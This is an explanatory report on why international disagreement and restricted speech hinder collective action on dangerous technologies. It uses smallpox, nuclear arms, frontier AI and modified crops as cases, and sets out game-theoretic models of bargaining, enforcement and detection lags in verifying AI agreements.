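# Why International Disagreement and Restricted Speech Make Collective Action on Dangerous Technology Hard

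## What joint action on a dangerous technology requires

Some technologies can harm people far outside the country that builds or uses them. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. Governments now have similar worries about engineered viruses and frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. No government can remove such a danger by regulating only its own territory, so control depends on several states acting together.

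In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox. The disease had stopped spreading in nature ten months earlier, and the virus almost certainly came from a research laboratory one floor below her workplace. She died in September. Her mother caught the disease and survived, and health officers ended the outbreak by isolating and vaccinating hundreds of contacts. A slower response could have let the virus reach countries that had spent years eliminating it and had no say over how a laboratory in Birmingham handled its samples.

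Technological risk is the chance of large-scale harm from accidents with a technology, its misuse, or its uncontrolled behaviour. In the smallpox case, the country hosting the research got the benefits and paid for the precautions, but the possible harm fell on everyone. Each country would have been safer if all gave up their samples, yet each had some reason to keep its own. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all restrained themselves but each has a reason not to. Governments solved it. Dozens of laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, and since the mid-1980s only two, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the virus. Most of the laboratories gave up little by agreeing, which is rarely true of agreements on nuclear weapons or AI.

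### Two forms of the problem

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the problem takes two forms that call for different remedies. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to keep to a safety limit on some line of research ("restrain") or ignore it ("race"). The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
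|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by showing restraint. Promising not to race doesn't change this unless there is a penalty for breaking the promise.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
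|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each state prefers mutual restraint to racing while the other holds back, so state A will hold back if it is sure state B will too. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing, since neither state wants to be the only one holding back.

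How sure A must be of B's restraint depends on how much A stands to lose. If the numbers measure value and not just rank, A should restrain itself when it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same. If being left behind is worth −5 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 87.5%. Reliable knowledge of the other side can therefore be enough to produce joint restraint in a stag hunt, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also requires some way of penalising a breach. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races in both forms in 1978.

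Joint action becomes harder as the number of states grows. Dasdan (2026) makes this point in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on coordination failures, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on games with many players. Suppose a state gains 10 by racing and does total harm of 100, which all states share equally. With five states, the racer bears 20 of that harm, so it has reason to stop. With twenty, it bears only 5, so it still gains by racing. But if all twenty race, each gains 10 and suffers 100.

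States deal with one another for decades, and this repetition can help them cooperate. Theorists have proved that the prospect of later punishment can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the players are patient and detect and punish breaches well enough. The political scientist James Fearon included the speed of detection in a model of how states bargain over and enforce agreements.

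Some rivalries are not collective action problems. If one party does better without an agreement, better monitoring will not produce one. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and Dasdan treats its drone war with Russia as a case where each side is driven to match the other. He does not assume that both would prefer a mutual limit, because in a war a limit may favour one of them.

### Whose effort counts

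A global public good, such as the absence of smallpox, benefits every country, including those that did nothing to supply it. In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorted these goods by whose effort determines the result.

- **Single best effort.** The result depends on the largest contribution. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one successful deflection would save everybody, and a capable state might have reason enough to pay for it alone.
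- **Total effort.** The result depends on the sum of all contributions, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Each state can leave the work to others, and the incentives often resemble a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Weakest link.** The result depends on the smallest contribution. Smallpox eradication would have failed if a single country had let the virus go on circulating. A state has good reason to do its part if all the others do theirs, which brings the problem closer to a stag hunt, but one government that cannot or will not act spoils the result for all.

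Barrett also discussed mutual restraint, where the good is states not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Restraint can also be a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant.

Engineered pathogens come closest to a pure weakest-link problem. A leak from one badly run laboratory can start a pandemic however careful the others are, although one successful effort may be enough to develop a vaccine. Nuclear arms pose more than one kind of problem. Limiting the largest arsenals depends on mutual restraint between a few rivals, while guarding weapons material is a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one poorly secured site.

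The kind of joint action AI requires depends on which danger one wants to prevent. If any developer could build a system that escapes control and harms everyone, safety is a weakest-link problem. If the first developer of a powerful and safe system could use it to protect the rest of the world, safety looks more like a best-effort problem, and a government that believes this has a reason to race. Preventing harms that build up from many separate uses, such as fraud, depends on total effort. These dangers can coexist, and a policy suited to one may make another worse.

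Researchers also disagree about which game AI developers and their governments are playing. Dasdan argues that racing is plausibly the better choice whatever others do, because the racer may capture the market or a military lead if rivals hold back, and a state that holds back falls behind if rivals press on. He thinks all would still prefer joint restraint, because a catastrophe would not spare the winner, nobody knows in advance who will win, and rivals can copy or steal a lead. He does not claim to have established either point in general, and he cites opposing work. In a formal model by Abraham and colleagues (2025), the race is a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values and a stag hunt for others. Katzke and Futerman (2024) hold that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma (another name for a stag hunt).

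Much of this disagreement depends on how a government weighs victory against disaster. In an invented example, a government assigns a value of 10 to winning a race that the other side has stayed out of, 6 to joint restraint, and −100 to a catastrophe that its own haste might cause. If the probability of catastrophe is *d*, racing alone is worth 10(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, which exceeds 6 only when *d* is below about 3.6 percent. A government that puts the risk at 1 percent is tempted to race against a restrained rival. One that puts it at 5 percent would rather match the rival's restraint, though it may still race if it expects the rival to race. Two governments with the same interests can therefore disagree about which game they are playing because they estimate the technology's risk differently.

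### AI beside older weapons

States have reached agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so these are the usual comparison. Dasdan compares them with AI on the eight points below.

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Source of demand | Mainly armed forces, beside a large civil industry | Mainly armed forces, beside civil nuclear power | Armed forces and markets together |
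| Separating civil from military work | Partly possible | Partly possible; enrichment is partly observable | Not possible |
| Checking compliance | Inspections of declared chemical plants; no such regime for biology | Physical materials and sites to inspect | Software is hard to observe; large computing sites are partly observable |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Stigma mixed with prestige | Prestige |
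| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and use |
| Time to reach an agreement | Decades | Decades | Possibly shorter |

The entries are one author's judgments, and some are better supported than others. The best supported is the one on civil and military use. The same models, training methods and chips serve both, so a limit on military AI would also restrict the civil economy, at a high economic cost. The row on checking is less one-sided than the rest, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime and large data centres are easier to find than a small biological laboratory. Entry to the frontier of AI is for now limited to a few very expensive projects, which helps negotiators, but others can copy those projects' results more cheaply, which makes agreement harder.

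The comparison of time is the weakest. Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, and a ban on their use followed in 1925 and a comprehensive treaty in 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, 23 years after the first use of nuclear weapons. Those intervals are measured, but the shorter period for AI is a conjecture about the time between the first credible evidence of danger and the deployment of a dangerous system. Governments could also learn from the use of chemical and nuclear weapons before they wrote the main treaties. Dasdan assumes that the most dangerous AI systems would not allow this.

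### From a hazard to an enforced rule

Whatever the technology, joint action has to get through roughly the same steps.

1. *Someone notices the hazard.* This is often a scientist, a doctor or an employee. Restricted speech, meaning legal or practical limits on what citizens, journalists and scientists may say in public, including self-censorship, can stop the warning from travelling. It is one reason why governments have been able to hide accidents.
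2. *People press for action.* Restricted speech obstructs this as well. So do vested interests, groups that profit from present arrangements and would lose by a new rule, when they pay for pressure in the other direction.
3. *States agree on terms.* Here disagreement between nations does most of its damage. Governments may all want a rule and still want different rules, or differ over which danger the rule should address.
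4. *Governments adopt the terms.* They ratify a treaty, pass laws and find money. Vested interests have a second opportunity here, since they can weaken or delay at home what diplomats have signed abroad.
5. *The parties check compliance.* The methods they use go by the name of verification. Restricted speech closes off one of them, which is reporting by a country's own citizens and scientists.
6. *The parties answer breaches.* Disagreement returns, because states with different interests will differ over whether a breach happened and who should bear the cost of a response.

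A failure at any step can undo the rest. If each of the six steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, all six would succeed only about 26 percent of the time.

Real cases are less orderly. A government can act on private scientific advice without public pressure, and an authoritarian government may adopt a rule faster than a parliament would. Freedom of speech also helps opponents of a rule campaign against it and spread doubt.

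### Speech, secrecy and autocracy

Restricted speech, state secrecy and autocracy affect different steps of joint action, though people often confuse them. Restricted speech means limits on what people outside the government may say. State secrecy means that a government withholds its own information. Free states do this too, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb in secret despite having an active press. Autocracy concerns how rulers gain and keep power, particularly whether citizens can remove them in a fair election.

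The three often occur together, but not always. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, describes national security law as a growing restraint on journalists in democracies as well as dictatorships. RSF (2026) gives the example of Japan, where state secrets legislation hampers reporting. The hardest partner for joint action is a closed state, where restricted speech and state secrecy together keep citizens and outsiders from learning what is done there.

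Researchers measure free expression mainly with three sets of data. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, combines ratings by thousands of country experts. Its freedom of expression index runs from 0 to 1. According to Our World in Data's *Freedom of expression index* (2025), it covers political discussion at home and in public, the media's freedom to present different political views, and academic and cultural expression. RSF ranks 180 countries and territories on press freedom, based on the political, economic, legal, social and security conditions in which journalists work. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores political rights and civil liberties together on 25 indicators worth up to four points each. Its category for expression and belief covers the media, religion, academic freedom and private discussion. This category accounts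 for only 16 of the 100 points, so a country's total depends more on other factors, such as elections and courts, than on speech.

The first column of figures in the table below is V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index for 2025, the main measure in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The index combines free elections, including freedom of expression, with legal checks on the executive, so it serves here as a measure of autocracy. The table also gives the press ranking from RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026* (2026) and the overall and internet freedom scores from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. It includes only the Gulf states that invest heavily in AI.

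| | Liberal democracy, 0–1 (Nord and colleagues) | Press freedom rank of 180 (RSF) | Overall freedom, out of 100 (Freedom House) | Internet freedom, out of 100 (Freedom House) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 25 | 89 | 76 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 18 | 92 | 76 |
| United States | 0.57 | 64 | 81 | 73 |
| India | 0.26 | 157 | 62 | 51 |
| Qatar | 0.09 | 75 | 25 | no score |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 158 | 18 | 28 |
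| Russia | 0.06 | 172 | 12 | 17 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | 176 | 9 | 25 |
| China | 0.04 | 178 | 9 | 9 |

China, Russia and Saudi Arabia come near the bottom on every measure. India and Qatar are harder to place. India ranks one place above the United Arab Emirates for press freedom, although its overall freedom score is more than three times as high. Qatar has almost the same democracy score as the Emirates but ranks 83 places higher for press freedom. Revue Conflits' *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* questions that gap, noting that RSF itself acknowledges how often Qatari media follow the official line. Ranks also show only relative position, so a country can rise because others have fallen. National scores are a poor guide to any one workplace, so a negotiator cannot learn from them whether a virologist at a state institute, or an engineer at an AI company,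 could report a danger safely.

The United States fell seven places in RSF's ranking in 2026. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) records a three-point drop, to the country's lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, and lists threats and reprisals for nonviolent speech among the causes. Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, and they put its freedom of expression at its lowest level in 60 years. This is part of a wider decline. By their count, freedom of expression was deteriorating in 44 countries in 2025, up from seven in 2005.

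## How rival terms and slow detection defeat an agreement

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt treat restraint as a single choice, but governments can write a treaty in many ways and usually disagree about which version is best. A limit on AI training could start from today's level or a higher one, and could include military systems or exempt them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states which want to cooperate nearly always have to settle on one agreement and then keep each other from breaking it. Earlier scholars had tended to see only one of these problems in each dispute, treating arms control as a problem of enforcement and air traffic rules as one of coordination. Fearon put both problems into one model and found that a condition which makes a deal easier to enforce can also make it slower to reach.

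### The model

Two states can cooperate under either of two deals, *x* and *y*. Each deal is a number between 0 and 1 equal to state 1's yearly benefit, and state 2 gets the rest. State 1 prefers *x*, the larger number, and state 2 prefers *y*. If *x* is 0.8 and *y* is 0.2, each state gets 0.8 a year under its favourite deal and 0.2 under the other. Both states prefer either deal to none.

In the first stage, each state holds out for the terms it prefers until one accepts the other's. The second stage is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each state repeatedly chooses whether to keep the deal or cheat. These are the yearly payoffs, with state 1's first.

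| | State 2 keeps the deal | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 keeps the deal** | *z*, 1 − *z* | −*b*, *a* |
| **State 1 cheats** | *a*, −*b* | −*c₁*, −*c₂* |

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *z* | State 1's share under the chosen deal (either *x* or *y*); state 2 gets 1 − *z* |
| *a* | Yearly gain from cheating while the other side keeps the deal; always above 1, so cheating beats any honest share for a while |
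| *b* | Yearly loss of a state that keeps the deal while the other cheats; larger than *a* |
| *c₁*, *c₂* | Yearly cost to each state of having no cooperation, both during the standoff and after a deal has collapsed |
| *r* | Discount rate; a low *r* means that a state cares a lot about the future |
| Δ | Detection lag, the time between a breach and the moment the other side can respond |

A state with a low *c* loses little if there is no deal, and Fearon treats it as the more powerful of the two states.

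### When a deal holds

Fearon assumes that once either state sees the other cheat, both stop cooperating for good. He chose this simple and severe punishment for convenience, and his main results do not depend on it.

State 1 then compares two streams of payoffs. If it keeps the deal it gets *z* a year indefinitely, which is worth *z*/*r* today. (At *r* = 0.05, a permanent yearly payoff is worth twenty times its size.) If it cheats it gets *a* a year until the lag is over and −*c₁* a year from then on. Let *k* = exp(−*r*Δ), the weight that the state gives today to everything after the lag. Cheating is then worth [*a*(1 − *k*) − *c₁k*]/*r*, so state 1 keeps the deal if

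*z* ≥ *a*(1 − *k*) − *c₁k*, which rearranges to *k* ≥ (*a* − *z*)/(*a* + *c₁*).

Taking logarithms turns this into a ceiling on the lag. State 2's ceiling has the same form, with its share 1 − *z* in place of *z*. A deal is enforceable only if it satisfies both:

*r*Δ ≤ min{ ln[(*a* + *c₁*)/(*a* − *z*)], ln[(*a* + *c₂*)/(*a* − 1 + *z*)] }

The victim's loss, *b*, drops out, because a state deciding whether to cheat does not count the harm it does to the other.

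Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.05 a year, both *c*'s are 0.1, *a* is 1.5, and it takes five years to find and answer a breach. Cheating is then worth about 5.1. A state with a share of 0.5 gets 10 from keeping the deal, so it stays honest, but a state with a share of 0.2 gets only 4 and cheats. Lopsided deals fail first because the state with the smaller share has less to lose. With these values, an equal deal holds only if the other side can find and answer cheating within about 9.4 years, and a 0.2/0.8 deal only within about 4.2. If the gain from cheating is larger, with *a* at 5, the limits fall to about 2.5 and 1.2 years.

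### How long states hold out

Each year that state 1 holds out, it loses *c₁* from the lack of cooperation and forgoes the *y* it could have had by giving in. But state 2 might give in first, and state 1 would then get an extra *x* − *y* every year, worth (*x* − *y*)/*r* today. Game theorists call this contest a war of attrition.

If waiting clearly paid, a state would never give in, and if it clearly did not, the state would give in at once. A standoff of uncertain length is therefore possible only when the cost of waiting and the expected gain balance. For state 1 they balance when

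*h₂* × (*x* − *y*)/*r* = *y* + *c₁*,

where *h₂* is the yearly rate at which state 2 gives in. This makes *h₂* equal to *r*(*y* + *c₁*)/(*x* − *y*). The same reasoning for state 2 gives *h₁* = *r*(1 − *x* + *c₂*)/(*x* − *y*). Since the standoff ends as soon as either state gives in, its expected length is 1 divided by the sum of the two rates:

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c₁* + *c₂* − (*x* − *y*)])

With *r* at 0.05 and both *c*'s at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 between the deals gives an expected delay of 4 years, and a gap of 0.6 gives 20 years. Actual delays vary widely around these averages. The chance of a settlement within the first year is about 22 percent with the smaller gap and 5 percent with the larger.

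Long standoffs are possible in the model but not inevitable. The figures apply only if neither state gives in at the outset. In other solutions one state does, and there is no delay. In one of Fearon's examples, where having no deal harms the states far more, they settle within a year about 63 percent of the time even in the slowest solution.

### Patience helps enforcement and prolongs bargaining

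The discount rate appears in both formulas. If *r* falls from 0.05 to 0.025, an equal deal with *a* at 1.5 can survive a detection lag of nearly 19 years instead of 9.4, but the expected standoff over a gap of 0.6 also doubles, from 20 years to 40. A patient state is less tempted to cheat because it would lose many years of cooperation. It also has more reason to fight over the terms, because it will live with them for many years and minds the wait less.

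Earlier theorists had mostly stressed the first effect and recommended long-lasting institutions to support cooperation. Fearon's model implies that the longer governments expect an agreement to last, the harder they will bargain over it. He found this in trade talks under the GATT, the postwar agreement on trade rules. Governments expected the results to bind them, and they repeatedly let talks stall over who should make the last concessions. In the Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came only just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired in 1967.

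A statistical test supports the prediction. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) used a random sample of agreements from different fields. Agreements without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. This doesn't prove that the lack of an end date caused the delay, because negotiators choose the duration and may make agreements permanent in the fields where terms are hardest to settle. Still, it suggests that a five-year treaty on a fast-changing technology would give governments less to fight over, though they would have to negotiate again when it expired.

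### Why unenforceable agreements attract empty negotiation

If states expect that neither deal would survive, they have no reason to bargain seriously. A government can refuse every offer and lose little, or accept one it does not intend to keep. In such cases, Fearon expected talks about how to make monitoring possible, vague commitments that serve some other political purpose, or no talks.

He found something like this in the 1950s. The Soviet government refused on-site inspections because it did not trust American promises that the inspectors would not spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." American administrations argued that disarmament proposals were unenforceable without inspections. Proposals still continued, but the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was more interested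 in using them to win over public opinion than in limiting arms.

Serious bargaining began when the parties could check the result. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory and respond with tests of its own. Talks on banning all tests, including underground ones, had stalled for years over how many inspections to allow and how to conduct them. Reconnaissance satellites then let each side count the other's missile sites, and the SALT I talks of 1969–72 turned to the terms themselves, such as which missiles to count and how many missile defences each side could have.

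Poor monitoring was only one reason for the failure in the 1950s, so the decade is not a clean test of its effect. Fearon cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who concluded that most American officials would have preferred an arms race even if they could have verified a limit. Fearon reads the period as a war of attrition. Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, which gave the United States a reason to wait for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise holds that in present-day arms control, both sides have to be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one.

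Trade policy also produces vague commitments. Konken and Lee (2020), in *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs*, counted 54 framework agreements that the United States had signed where talks on a full trade or investment treaty had failed. These agreements average three to five pages and consist mostly of declarations. They may prepare for stronger agreements later, and their existence does not show that fear of cheating stopped the fuller treaties.

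*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) also warns that scholars and commentators often take the existence of talks as a sign that states are becoming more cooperative, when negotiators may be seeking an advantage. Serious negotiations can mislead observers too, because of what Fearon calls a selection effect. Researchers find that diplomats in these negotiations argue mostly about terms and seldom about cheating, but this doesn't show that enforcement is unimportant, because serious negotiations may never have started where enforcement looked hopeless.

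### Where the obstacles enter the model

Fearon did not write about restricted speech, and his model does not include vested interests, so matching his symbols to these obstacles is this report's interpretation. On this reading, divergent aims widen the gap *x* − *y*, and closed states lengthen Δ. Vested interests lower *c* when they persuade a government that it can do well without an agreement, and raise *a* when they stand to profit from a breach.

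The dispute in the table starts mild and gets worse with each row, with *r* fixed at 0.05. The last column gives the longest detection lag at which the state with the smaller share would still keep the deal.

| | *x* − *y* | *a* | *c₁* = *c₂* | Expected delay | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dispute (0.6 or 0.4) | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 4 years | 7.5 years |
| Aims diverge (0.8 or 0.2) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 20 years | 4.2 years |
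| Cheating also pays more | 0.6 | 5 | 0.1 | 20 years | 1.2 years |
| Having no deal also costs less | 0.6 | 5 | 0.02 | 27 years | 0.9 years |

The further apart the states' aims are, the longer they bargain and the more the loser is tempted to abandon the share it ends up with. The speed of detection also affects the bargaining. In the second row, a five-year detection lag makes both deals unenforceable, so the states have nothing serious to discuss. Cutting the lag to four years makes both enforceable, but the states may then spend an average of 20 years arguing over which to adopt. The better monitoring is still progress, because the states are now arguing over deals they could enforce.

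Fearon uses one detection lag for both states. If one state is open and the other closed, the closed state's breaches will take longer to detect, and that longer lag limits the deal. Suppose they stay hidden for 12 years, a long but not absurd time given how long the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme it had promised not to have. With *a* at 1.5 and *c* at 0.1, the closed state would keep a deal only if its share were at least 0.62. The open state would keep a deal on almost any terms if the other side could catch it within a year. The only stable deals would therefore favour the state that is harder to watch, and the open state's voters might well refuse them.

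Closer monitoring can shorten the lag, but it can also expose the monitored state to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the access a state gives the other side to prove its compliance may also show an adversary how to attack it. In Fearon's terms, inspections that shorten the lag in detecting one state's cheating can raise *a* for the other, which may then gain more by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman use this problem to explain why the most successful naval limits between the world wars covered only the largest warships, which rivals could count through ordinary espionage. New technology does not necessarily help, because tools that reveal more about compliance may also reveal more of military value, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) observes.

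### When the time to respond keeps shrinking

Fearon holds *a* and Δ constant, a questionable assumption for AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI while continuing safety research. One is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. But both countries keep adding chips and data centres during the pause, and the model assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that began after one year would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7. The leader would then have less than half as long to find the breach and respond as it had at the start of the pause, even though the gap in capability had not changed.

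Gan replaces Fearon's fixed lag with a chance of detection, which both countries can raise by paying for more monitoring. A country's payoff is 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, 2.5 if both pause, and 1.0 in an open race, which is the result if a cheater is caught in time. Cheating therefore stops being better than pausing once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent. As the time available for detection shrinks, keeping the chance at 32 percent takes more intensive monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 each country gains by pausing instead of racing. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

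These dates are illustrative, because Gan assumed the payoffs and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. He also assumes that catching up with a paused leader is a decisive gain. Meeting the minimum for deterrence would not make the agreement safe, because a country that did cheat would still escape timely detection 68 percent of the time. Even with different numbers, it seems likely that a monitoring scheme that is fast enough when governments sign could be too slow two years later.

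Negotiators could also try to lower *a*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, suggests comparing possible agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. A smaller head start would tempt fewer governments to defect, even if detection is slow.

How quickly a violation would be detected depends partly on how much a government hides. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates world production at 20.2 million AI chips and traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It estimates that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would be difficult but not impossible to conceal, and smaller sites would be easier. Where it is safe to speak, whistleblowers could help find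 hidden sites.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes two states, two possible deals, full information on both sides and no domestic politics. Fearon relaxed the full-information assumption in a second version, where each state knows its own cost of having no agreement but not the other's. States with low costs then hold out longest, because waiting is how they prove their costs are low. With costs between 1 and 2 and *r* at 0.05, a state whose cost is 1.9 gives in after about a year, and one whose cost is 1.1 gives in after about 34 years. Delay still grows as *r* falls.

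When more than two states negotiate, one that holds out also risks the others making a deal without it. France and Germany used that threat against Britain during talks on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty on the European internal market. The threat works only against a state the others can do without, so it would have little force against the United States or China in an agreement on frontier AI.

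*Reelection and Renegotiation* (2016) adds an election to the bargaining and finds that the prospect of a new government sometimes helps talks succeed and sometimes makes them fail. Even without elections, a government's agencies have to agree on each offer, which is one of Fearon's reasons for allowing only two deals in his model.

Fearon's model also assumes that cheating does not change the balance of power. Punishment works because both states return to the same costly rivalry as before. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, suggests that an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly, leaving the loser with nothing to threaten. Even a gradual shift causes trouble, because the state gaining strength cannot credibly promise to respect today's terms later. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* bases an experiment on a bargaining model in which the parties' strength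 changes. In that model, the parties do worse the more likely they are to meet again, so patience can hurt them, an effect that Fearon's model does not include.

Allowing intermediate compromises would remove some of the delay. Two states that could pick a point between 0.8 and 0.2 might settle on 0.5, which is also the easiest deal to enforce when their costs are equal. In standard models with full information and unlimited offers, states usually agree at once, whatever the discount rate. If they have private information, delay can return, because a state may refuse a fair compromise to show that it is strong enough to demand more. Fearon concluded that bargaining theory gave no clear answer for this case.

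Side payments can also help states reach agreement where the rule itself is hard to divide. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay describe in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* how the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year to keep American cotton subsidies that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal. In their model, states with full information and enough money choose the policy with the largest joint gain and use payments to divide that gain. Without payments, the policy depends on which state is stronger.

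In Fearon's model, state 1 could get its preferred 0.8 deal and pay 0.3 a year to state 2, leaving each with 0.5. With *a* at 1.5, the longest tolerable detection lag would rise from 4.2 years to about 7.6, even if state 2 kept collecting the payments until it was caught cheating. A single payment at signing might win state 2's consent, but it would not reduce the later temptation to cheat, since state 2 would keep the money either way.

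Kennard and colleagues show that the option of paying can also make failure more likely when the state making an offer does not know how well the other would do without a deal. If the proposer loses little by conceding on policy, it may make a generous offer when it has nothing else to give, but a less generous one when it has to give up money. Their model also assumes that each state can put a price on policy. A government that sees inspections or open debate as a threat to its hold on power may refuse any sum other states could pay.

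## What nations disagree about when they discuss dangerous technology

In Fearon's model, two states argue over how to divide a benefit whose size they both know. Governments discussing a dangerous technology often disagree about other things too, such as what they want from it (a dispute over values), how likely harm is, who should pay for precautions, and who has the right to make the rules. Diplomats can express any of these objections in the same words, so it helps to ask what would change a government's position. Evidence can settle a dispute about likelihood and money can settle one about cost, but neither helps much with a dispute over values.

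The Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018) compared moral preferences across countries by asking visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They made about 40 million choices in 233 countries and territories. People nearly everywhere preferred to save more lives over fewer, and humans over animals. The preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. The visitors were volunteers, not a fair sample of any country, but the pattern suggests that nations often rank the same values differently.

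The dispute over the ozone layer was largely about likelihood. In the mid-1980s governments disagreed about how much CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that the layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out, partly because of this evidence and partly because industry had begun to develop substitutes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, so evidence of this kind may come more slowly for AI.

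Indonesia's quarrel with the World Health Organization (WHO) was mainly about cost. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Indonesia did not doubt that the virus was dangerous. In 2011 WHO members agreed that manufacturers using such samples would contribute money and reserve some of their products for countries in need.

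States disagree about who may make the rules on cybercrime. The Council of Europe opened a convention on the subject for signature in 2001. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, observe that states with no part in drafting the Council's conventions have refused to ratify them and have called for talks at the United Nations. The UN adopted its own cybercrime convention in 2024, and much of it resembles the older one. Russia, which led the campaign for the UN convention, also objected to part of the older one's content, a clause that lets police obtain some data stored abroad without asking the government there.

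### The quarrel over modified crops

American farmers began growing genetically modified maize and soya on a large scale in 1996. The European Union approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In 1999, five of its governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. All the main parties were democracies with a free press, so restricted speech cannot explain the dispute that followed.

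Both sides in the dispute over trade in living modified organisms said they disagreed about precaution, meaning how far a government may restrict something before anyone has shown that it does harm. The Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on this trade, allows a country to refuse an import even if scientists are uncertain how much harm it could do. A group of exporting countries that included the United States, Canada and Argentina had wanted refusals to rest on firmer scientific evidence. None of those three countries has joined the protocol.

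In 2003 the three complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the European delays. A WTO panel ruled in their favour on narrow grounds in 2006. It found that the Union had caused undue delay by suspending approvals, and that six member states had banned particular crops without an adequate risk assessment, although the Union's own scientific committees had already judged those crops safe. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe in general, or whether a government may ever be this cautious about them.

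All four kinds of disagreement were involved.

- **Likelihood of harm.** European critics feared effects on health and wild plants that might take years to appear. American regulators thought that an approved crop was no riskier than its conventional equivalent.
- **Cost.** American estimates put lost maize exports at about $300 million a year. Labelling would also have forced exporters to keep modified and ordinary grain apart, while European shoppers saw little benefit from crops designed mainly to help farmers. Under the protocol, an importing country can make the exporter pay for the risk assessment.
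- **Who may make rules.** Exporters preferred the WTO, where a restriction needs a scientific basis. The Union wanted the protocol to count too, but the panel declined to apply it because the complaining countries were not parties. The negotiators had avoided this question in the protocol's preamble, which states that the treaty does not change existing obligations and also that it is not subordinate to other agreements.
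- **Values.** Many Europeans objected to industrial farming, corporate control of seeds or interference with nature, and proof of safety would not have answered them.

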